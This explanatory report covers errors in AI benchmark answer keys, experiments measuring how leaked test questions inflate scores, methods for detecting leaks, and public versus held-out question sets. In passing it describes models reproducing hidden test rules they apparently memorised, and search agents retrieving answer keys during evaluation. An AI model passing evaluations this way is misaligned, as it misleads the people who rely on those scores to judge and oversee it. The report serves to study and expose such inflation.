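The organisers' first clean-up of Humanity's Last Exam included a bug bounty that ended on March 21, 2025. Scale AI reported that models' scores on the remaining 2,500 questions were similar to their earlier scores.

That July, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used independent experts and its own agent, which searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share more precisely at nearly 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a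 smaller, vetted set.

The organisers responded by running their own checks, which put the error rate at 18%, and revised their paper. Their figure for the whole public set is 15.4%. FutureHouse's figure covers only two subjects, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The two sides also used different standards. A published paper can contradict a correct answer if the paper is wrong or describes a different case, and an expert may accept a wrong answer because it matches a common belief that research has overturned.

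In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the reviewers chose or combined them. In total, 1,143 questions were revised and 689 remained undecided.

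The share of sound questions could be higher than 27%. Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that a question was correct, and many of their revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. They also left questions undecided when they lacked the expertise to judge them, which was common in engineering and the humanities.

One of the wrong answers concerned a way of speeding up language models in which a small draft model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the larger model would accept a proposal if both were the same model. The key gave a rate below 1 because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in different calculations. But the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 1.

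Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns cover only questions in which they had changed the question or the answer:

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised only, original | Revised only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
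| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All of the overall gain comes from the revised questions, so dividing a model's gain in the second column by its gain in the fourth gives the share of the test that was revised. For most of the models, this is about 26%. That share is higher than the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes questions with unclear wording or faulty formulas as well as those with wrong answers.

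The models kept their order, but the gaps between them didn't grow as the simple formula predicts. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. The revised questions were relatively easy. Grok 4.1 solved 43% of them after correction, compared with about 24% of the rest. Many had probably passed the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong. But the rest include the undecided questions, some of them surely faulty, which lowers the scores on that group. Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence when making repairs, which may have moved some keys towards the answers models tend to give.

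The corrections also made models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28. Some of the severe overconfidence that the organisers reported at launch may therefore have come from errors in the answer key, which caused confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up selection, is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions, and 272 of its questions include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. The company now lists the original benchmark as a legacy test. Cutting the set from 2,500 questions to 1,000 widens the 95% margin of error for a model scoring 50% from about 2 points to about 3. Wrong answer keys at the organisers' rate of 15.4% would lower the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% by 9 points. The smaller set is therefore better if its makers removed most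 of the errors.

### Software tests that reject correct code

The tests that serve as a software benchmark's answer key can reject code that works or accept code that doesn't.

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In 2026, it audited the 138 of those 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they found.

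OpenAI reports that about 49 of the roughly 82 tasks with serious faults had tests that were too narrow. In one, the model must change a diagram-drawing tool so that it can read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. About 26 tasks had tests that were too wide. One describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails.

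OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, human-written fix and tests, and let it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much each of the three revealed, and OpenAI checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the details to them. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This shows that they had seen those tasks, but measuring how much that raised their scores requires a controlled experiment.

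Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gets from leaked solutions. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. A better programmer who didn't know Django's release notes would probably have failed. Such a flaw can change how two models rank, whereas a wrong answer key lowers both models' scores.

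OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, their tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

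The filter covered the whole public set, so this estimate applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed.

The best models had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, although the maximum would be 70% if 30% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass. To score 80.3%, even a model that solved every sound task would have needed to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete code can pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. An audit limited to tasks that models failed, like that of SWE-bench Verified, will miss most of these faults.

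### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU is much easier than these benchmarks, yet it also contains errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions checked by hand, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions had an error. Some were copying mistakes, where the original source gave B as the answer and MMLU recorded C.

In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to find possible errors in MMLU's answer key. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out those on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. There were 69, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Yue and Vance could settle 63 of the disputes, partly by using the corrections in MMLU-Redux,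 and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

One disputed question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

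The method missed more known errors than it found. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and all twelve models agreed against only 34 of them, or 40%. If the method catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found would put the total at about 158, or 3% of the questions. The true number is probably higher, because blatant errors are easier for both people and models to spot, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance.

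### Auditing by model agreement

Searching for errors in this way takes little extra work, because testers usually have the models' answers already and experts need to check only dozens of questions instead of thousands. The method works because a question has one right answer but usually several wrong ones, so models that make unrelated mistakes rarely all choose the same wrong option.

How far to trust a flag depends on how hard the benchmark is. Let w be the share of wrong keys, c the chance that all the models agree on the right answer when the key is wrong, and s the chance that they all make the same mistake when the key is right. Then

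share of flags that are real errors = wc / (wc + (1 − w)s)

On an easy test, 5% of the answer keys might be wrong (w), and the audit might flag 80% of the wrong keys (c) and 0.2% of the correct ones (s). About 95% of the flags would then be real errors. On a very hard test, w might be 15%, c only 10% and s 15%, so only about 11% of the flags would be real. An auditor who replaced every flagged key on both tests would damage the harder one, because most of the replaced keys would have been correct and the new ones would be mistakes the models share.

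Models share many mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that read images on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, versus 26% to 27% when the researchers randomly matched answers from different questions. The key must be wrong in some of those cases, but the models probably also learned similar misconceptions from similar data.

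In medicine, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which a model's eight candidate answers all agreed. According to the answer keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three medical tests, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. When shown published evidence against its answer, the model abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

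*From Small to Large* (2026) used a more careful design for a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer keys for 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models had missed, and 60 random ones that all twelve had solved. The questions were shuffled and shown without any model's answer, and Opus had to choose its own answer before judging the key. It flagged 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, agreed with 125 of those flags. Among 94 questions that no model solved and on which at least eight gave the same answer, the second reviewer upheld flags on 59, or 63%. In the MMLU study, all the settled disputes were real errors.

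The 60 questions that every model had solved are a useful control, because an auditor that flags many of them is probably too quick to flag errors. The main weakness is that, even with this design, an AI auditor may share the misconceptions of the models it checks. Doctors have yet to review the published flags.

Human authors can drift towards the models' answers too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a benchmark whose contributors saw models' replies to their questions, and many revised a question or an answer as a result. They had often found a real mistake, but an unsure author may also switch to an answer just because five models agree on it. The organisers later sent the questions that no model had solved back to their authors for another review. In that review, the models' results only determined which questions people rechecked. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics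 exams, used models' results in the same way. It flagged questions that at most one model had answered correctly, compared their keys with the original exam material, and found two wrong keys.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Correcting a benchmark usually changes models' scores far more than their ranking. After corrections to FrontierMath, GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4 doubled, but the rankings stayed similar. All seven models in the table from Zhai and colleagues gained 8 to 12 points and kept their places. In *From Small to Large*, removing the 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two or three points and changed the order only by breaking a tie between two DeepSeek models.

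The disputed MMLU questions could not have changed any ranking among the twelve models, because all twelve gave the same answer to each and lost the same point. The errors that matter for a ranking are on questions where the models disagree, and a search for unanimous answers misses those. *From Small to Large* examined 445 disagreements, and both reviewers agreed that the question was faulty in 60 of them, mostly because of ambiguous wording.

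Rankings are less reliable when models' scores are close. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. On the whole test, it still trailed Claude Opus 4.6, but by 3.5 points instead of 5.6. If the original gap had been 2 points, a change of that size would have put GPT-5.2 ahead. A buyer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores would need to know which of the disputed questions each model failed.

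Benchmark errors matter more when a company's safety rules take effect at a fixed score. If a company had planned to add precautions once a model reached 50% on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 would have scored well below that threshold on the original problems and far above it on the corrected ones. Forecasters who plot scores over time also have to rerun older models on the corrected problems, or the correction will look like a sudden leap in ability.

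## Experiments on contamination: how much leaked questions raise scores

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did not establish how many points the leaked tasks had added to models' scores. Researchers have measured such gains by comparing a model's scores with those of a copy trained without the questions, or by comparing scores on old questions with scores on similar ones that can't have leaked. The measured gains range from zero to more than 50 percentage points.

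### How questions reach a model

The simplest leak is a word-for-word copy of a test question in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One of its later training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

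Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task in other words or a broader task whose solution also solves the test question. A translated question would also be a semantic duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Some duplication is unavoidable. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having heard of MBPP.

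Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data even if nobody copies the benchmark itself. In its report on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, VentureBeat notes that tasks taken from public GitHub projects come with a problem statement, a discussion and often the exact solution, all of which may already be in that data.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using any test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter the training data. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a slower process that does not require bad faith. Researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark, so over time the techniques become fitted to it.

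Finally, a model with web access can find the answer during the test.

### Planting questions early in training

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of copies by training language models from scratch with questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, inserted at random points in the training text. They repeated some groups of questions more often than others and left out 10,000 questions entirely. The table gives each model's accuracy on four of the groups. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, and each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

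| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of each leaked question added 6 points to the smallest model's score and 16 to the largest model's, so larger models memorize more from a few copies. But the effect shrinks as a model is trained on more text. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when trained on 40 tokens per parameter, and no measurable amount when trained on 300.

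Models can forget leaked questions if training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues put all the copies of the questions into one stretch near the start of training and then continued with clean text. After another 100 tokens per parameter, even 144 copies of a question gave no measurable advantage. But a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million clean tokens never fully forgot the questions. Copies spread evenly through training raised scores more than copies bunched near the beginning or the end.

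They repeated the test on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Training it on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reused the same questions in a new training run and also found significant forgetting.

Current models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on more than 200, so a few copies of a question early in its training probably had little effect on its final scores. Bordt and colleagues estimated from the training settings of the larger Llama 3 405B that it had probably forgotten the first 10% of its data, but copies in the other 90% could still have raised its scores.

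Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, but MATH requires a model to write out its solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems and solutions to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to about ten copies made almost no difference, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to their maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would be likely to produce.

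Long answers are harder to reproduce from memory. A model that picks each token of a memorised solution correctly 99% of the time would reproduce a 400-token solution without error only 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2% of the time, although it could easily pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Consistent with this, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of only about 2.

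### Leaks late in training

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, comes late in the process, so there is less training afterward that could erase the effect of a leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The leak raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 21.7% to 40.0%, but made no difference on the easier AMC. Fine-tuning the same model on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more than the leak did, to 61.2%.

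*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) simulated negligence by training models for one pass over a mixture of benchmark questions and 20,000 ordinary examples, and fraud by training them for three passes over the benchmark alone. The models memorised the questions and kept their general abilities, so testing those abilities would not have exposed the contamination. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reached strong scores on a public leaderboard after training on the leaderboard's test sets.

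Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether reworded questions have the same effect as exact copies. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions of both halves:

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Rewordings, seen half | Rewordings, unseen half |
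|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on those it had, so it must have learned how to handle that type of question rather than memorised answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow if it doesn't carry over to related benchmarks. The model's score on another set of detective stories stayed flat, but at 28% it was hardly above the 24% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence that the gain was shallow. On MBPP, the rewordings also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

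They then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples in the Olmo data duplicate any given MBPP question, and they added rewordings of half the MuSR questions to the training data at the same rate. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained on clean data.

Calling this contamination "realistic" needs some qualification. The model saw four rewordings of each question ten times, or 40 exposures per question, and because all the questions in that half had duplicates at once, MuSR-like material made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, about 6 of the 11 points arose because the clean version got worse between the fifth and tenth pass. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the true effect could also be larger, since developers now often reword training data on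 purpose. Either way, comparing scores on public and hidden questions would miss this kind of gain, because the model improves on both.

### Writing a fresh twin of an old test

Researchers can't retrain commercial models without the leaked questions, but they can build a new test the same way as the old one and see whether scores fall. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling instructions as the originals.

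Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

drop = tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance accounts for about one point at most on 10,000 images. To separate the other two parts, they compared older and newer models. Newer models come from more years of tuning on the same test, so if tuning caused the drop, they should fall further. In fact they fell less. On ImageNet, the results lay close to the line

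new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

so a model with an old score of 60% dropped by 13.6 points and one with 80% by 11.4. The ranking barely changed either. Of the models listed in the paper's summary, none moved more than three places on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues could also restore the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by picking only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely cause of the drop.

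The main problem with every twin is that it may be harder than the original test. A careful team followed the original procedure and still produced a test that was more than 10 points harder, so a lower score on a twin is weak evidence of contamination unless someone has compared the difficulty of the two tests.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test built to resemble GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from AI. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problems where the two answers differed. After another audit and a selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 problems remained.

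Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether GSM1k is as hard as GSM8k. They paid annotators to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five, where the other four came from GSM8k. The annotators were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, though a test with so few people could miss a modest difference. Two models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets, but they were weak, and their scores may have been too low to show a gap.

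The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the Mistral models did better on GSM8k, while Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Those slightly higher scores are probably the best evidence that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8k, because a harder test should lower every model's score.

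Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its makers probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. This is plausible for school arithmetic, where the best models scored around 95% and a leak could barely raise their scores. Leaks may still raise scores on tests that are hard for frontier models.

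A similar problem has appeared more recently in tests of web research. BrowseComp asks questions that are supposed to require a long search, but The Decoder reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them without web access, and that Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of a Chinese version. These models may have seen the questions, or learned the facts from the same web pages that a search would find. In either case, BrowseComp no longer measures only the ability to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) replaces the questions with ones about recent information and keeps refreshing them.

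### Changing the details of a question

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing a twin. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their contaminated models on the MATH problems, first with only the wording changed and then with only the numbers changed. Scores fell to those of clean models, at most 0.04%, even for models trained on hundreds of copies of the originals. This match with clean models is good evidence of pure memorisation. But models this small can't do competition mathematics anyway, and a larger one might learn a method from the worked solutions and apply it to new numbers.

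MaxxBench tests frontier models on 89 DeepSWE tasks with changed requirements or starting code, and with solutions and tests updated to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison between the original and changed tasks with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are probably not due to chance. The standard error of each difference would be under 7 points even if the original and changed tasks were independent and each was attempted only once. It is smaller here because the tasks are paired and were attempted repeatedly.

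The drops show that the models' success depends partly on details of the original tasks, but not why. The models may have seen the originals or practised on very similar tasks, or the new versions may be harder, since an extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong. To find out whether the new versions are harder, testers would need to have people, or a model too old to have seen the originals, attempt both versions.

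Changing names or reordering the answer options keeps the difficulty closer to the original. Even then, a model could score lower because it is generally sensitive to wording or order. The pattern of errors is better evidence of memorization. If the right answer used to be option B and the model keeps choosing B after the options move, it is probably remembering the letter.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Schaeffer and Räuker found errors of this type in Kimi K3.1. Terminal-Bench grades agents with hidden tests, and Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appear only in those tests in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only been guessing.

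*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of this on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi-K3.1-Pro output hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, and Kimi-K3 did so on 1. When the models were asked to list their instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro output hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi-K3 on 6. Not every case is convincing. For example, when harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, a model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but it could have learned standard ranges for the four voices from harmony textbooks. The gap between the two models is stronger evidence than any single example.

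### Finding the answer during the test

Measurements suggest that most web leaks add little to the overall score. *Search-Time Data Contamination* looked at search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% in the 2025 version of the study. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added less than half a point to the overall score. The agents could also find answers elsewhere, so blocking one site doesn't remove the whole effect.

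Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of the pages that agents visited. They used six medical tests and mainly one agent, Tongyi Deep Research. Finding the answer to a question reliably helped, but finding only a page about the benchmark, or the question without its answer, did not. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answers were right 8% of the time before it found the answer and 90% of the time afterwards. Sometimes the website listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself.

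Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, but it varies between tests. On MedMCQA, a widely copied set of Indian exam questions, the agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions online, and leaving those questions out lowers its score from 87.3% to about 84.7%. On MedXpertQA, web access raised the score from 28% to 41%, but the agent found the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions online, so nearly all of that gain came from legitimate research.

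A model can also find leaked answers to many questions with almost no increase in its score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without.

### Detecting leaks

Developers usually look for leaks by searching their training data for text that also occurs in the benchmark, for example any matching run of 13 words or 50 characters. This finds exact copies but hardly any rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published methods to the duplicates they had found. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

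The AI judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used did better. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs. It was weaker on broader tasks that contain the test problem, missing 30% of these for CodeForces. A false alarm rate of 5.5% would also make the judge useless on raw training data, because if 4 in 10,000 examples are duplicates, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore first selected the 0.1% of examples closest in meaning to each question. For MBPP, about 40% of those were duplicates, and at that rate more than 90% of the flags would be correct.

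Benchmark makers can also place a canary string, a unique random code, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can reproduce it. Both methods fail when someone copies the questions without the code. A model may also reproduce the code because it was trained on a page that mentions the code but doesn't include the questions.

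Outsiders can't run any of these searches if the developer keeps the training data secret, but they can test the model's behaviour instead. Likelihood tests measure the probability a model assigns to the exact text of the benchmark, which should be unusually high if the model has memorised it. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to GSM8k also tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the correlation was only moderate (r² = 0.36). Models also assign high probabilities to fluent, conventional text that wasn't in their training data. For many commercial models, outsiders can't get these probabilities.

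In a completion test, the tester supplies the first half of a question and sees whether the model continues it word for word. The first half may reveal much of the second, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version. It gives a base model, one that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, some solved examples and a test question, and lets the model keep writing after it answers. It counts a leak only if the model then writes a different test question in full, with its options and reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and reproduced a typing error from one HumanEval problem. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and 0%.

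The strict rule still overcounts some leaks and undercounts others. It flags 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models tested, but WinoGrande's sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model can produce the second by varying the first. For ERNIE, it flags only 6% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but its own reference solutions. ERNIE has plainly memorized these problems, but the rule misses them because the model reproduces the HumanEval solutions instead.

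This test requires switching off a model's normal stopping point, which testers can seldom do with a closed model. Their remaining options are to question the model, as OpenAI did, or to compare its scores on old and new questions. If either method finds no sign of a leak, that is weak evidence that there was none, because a model can benefit from leaked questions without being able to recite them.

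### Does contamination explain much of the measured progress?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also estimates how much the leaks raise scores, by marking every leaked question wrong and recalculating the average over 20 benchmarks. Two of the four base models lose 1.3 and 1.5 points, another loses 5.0, and ERNIE loses 16.6 and falls from first place to last.

These losses can overstate inflation, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's score on GSM8k falls from 91.2% to 17.2% under this rule, and 80.1% of the questions are counted as leaked. So it solved about 86% of the questions not counted as leaked and 92% of the others. If 86% reflects its real ability, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 it lost. On OpenBookQA, it solved about 97% of the questions not counted as leaked and 99% of the others. ERNIE may also have memorised some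 of the questions not counted as leaked, as the HumanEval+ result suggests, in which case the true inflation would be larger.

Developers' own estimates have also differed widely. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's estimate that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that the overall effect was very small.

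Those who think leaked questions raise scores a lot can point to soft contamination, which is training data that resembles the tests but isn't caught by the usual filters. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that growing amounts of such data account for part of the progress on reasoning benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions.

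Leaked questions may raise scores only slightly, because models can forget them during training and strong models often solve fresh problems about as well as old ones. The GSM1k results also suggest a small effect. However, much of this evidence comes from easy tests or leaks early in training. Scores recently dropped by 13 and 16 points on altered coding tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is small on all current benchmarks, even if part of those drops comes from added difficulty.

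However, leaked answers can't explain all of AI's progress. AI systems have solved problems from FrontierMath Erdős that nobody had solved before, so there was no answer to leak. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as debunking AI's abilities.

Part of the disagreement is about what a benchmark score should mean. If developers train models on most of the tasks people commonly want done, a gain from training on look-alike questions is useful to a customer with those tasks, but misleading for someone who wants to know how the model will handle an unfamiliar problem. A leak too small to notice in a chart of progress over several years could also easily reverse the order of two leading models with nearly equal scores.

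## Public and held-out questions: how the splits work in practice

Many benchmark makers hide some of their questions or answers to prevent contamination and to detect overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden questions. But the sets are often too small or too different in difficulty for that comparison, and benchmark makers seldom publish it.

### Who gets to see what

FrontierMath's twelve public problems, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, are only samples, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the rest. Because those remaining problems aren't online, nobody can raise the scores by copying them from the web, and Epoch AI lets models use web search during the test. Keeping the problems private doesn't protect against a developer that already has them, and OpenAI has many of them.

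Humanity's Last Exam bases its official scores on 2,500 public questions, and the organisers keep a private set to check for overfitting from time to time. Scale AI, one of the organisers, describes the private questions as equal to the public ones in quality and difficulty. The private set could reveal a leak, but it can't stop the leak from raising the official score. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the benchmark, in which harder questions from the held-out set replace some easy ones.

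ARC-AGI has public practice, semi-private and fully private task sets. Competition entrants submit their programs, so the organisers can keep the fully private tasks to themselves. The 62.7% that ARC Prize reports for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is a semi-private score. A model trained on leaked semi-private tasks would do worse on the private ones, but this comparison can't be made for a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers, because it can't take the private test.

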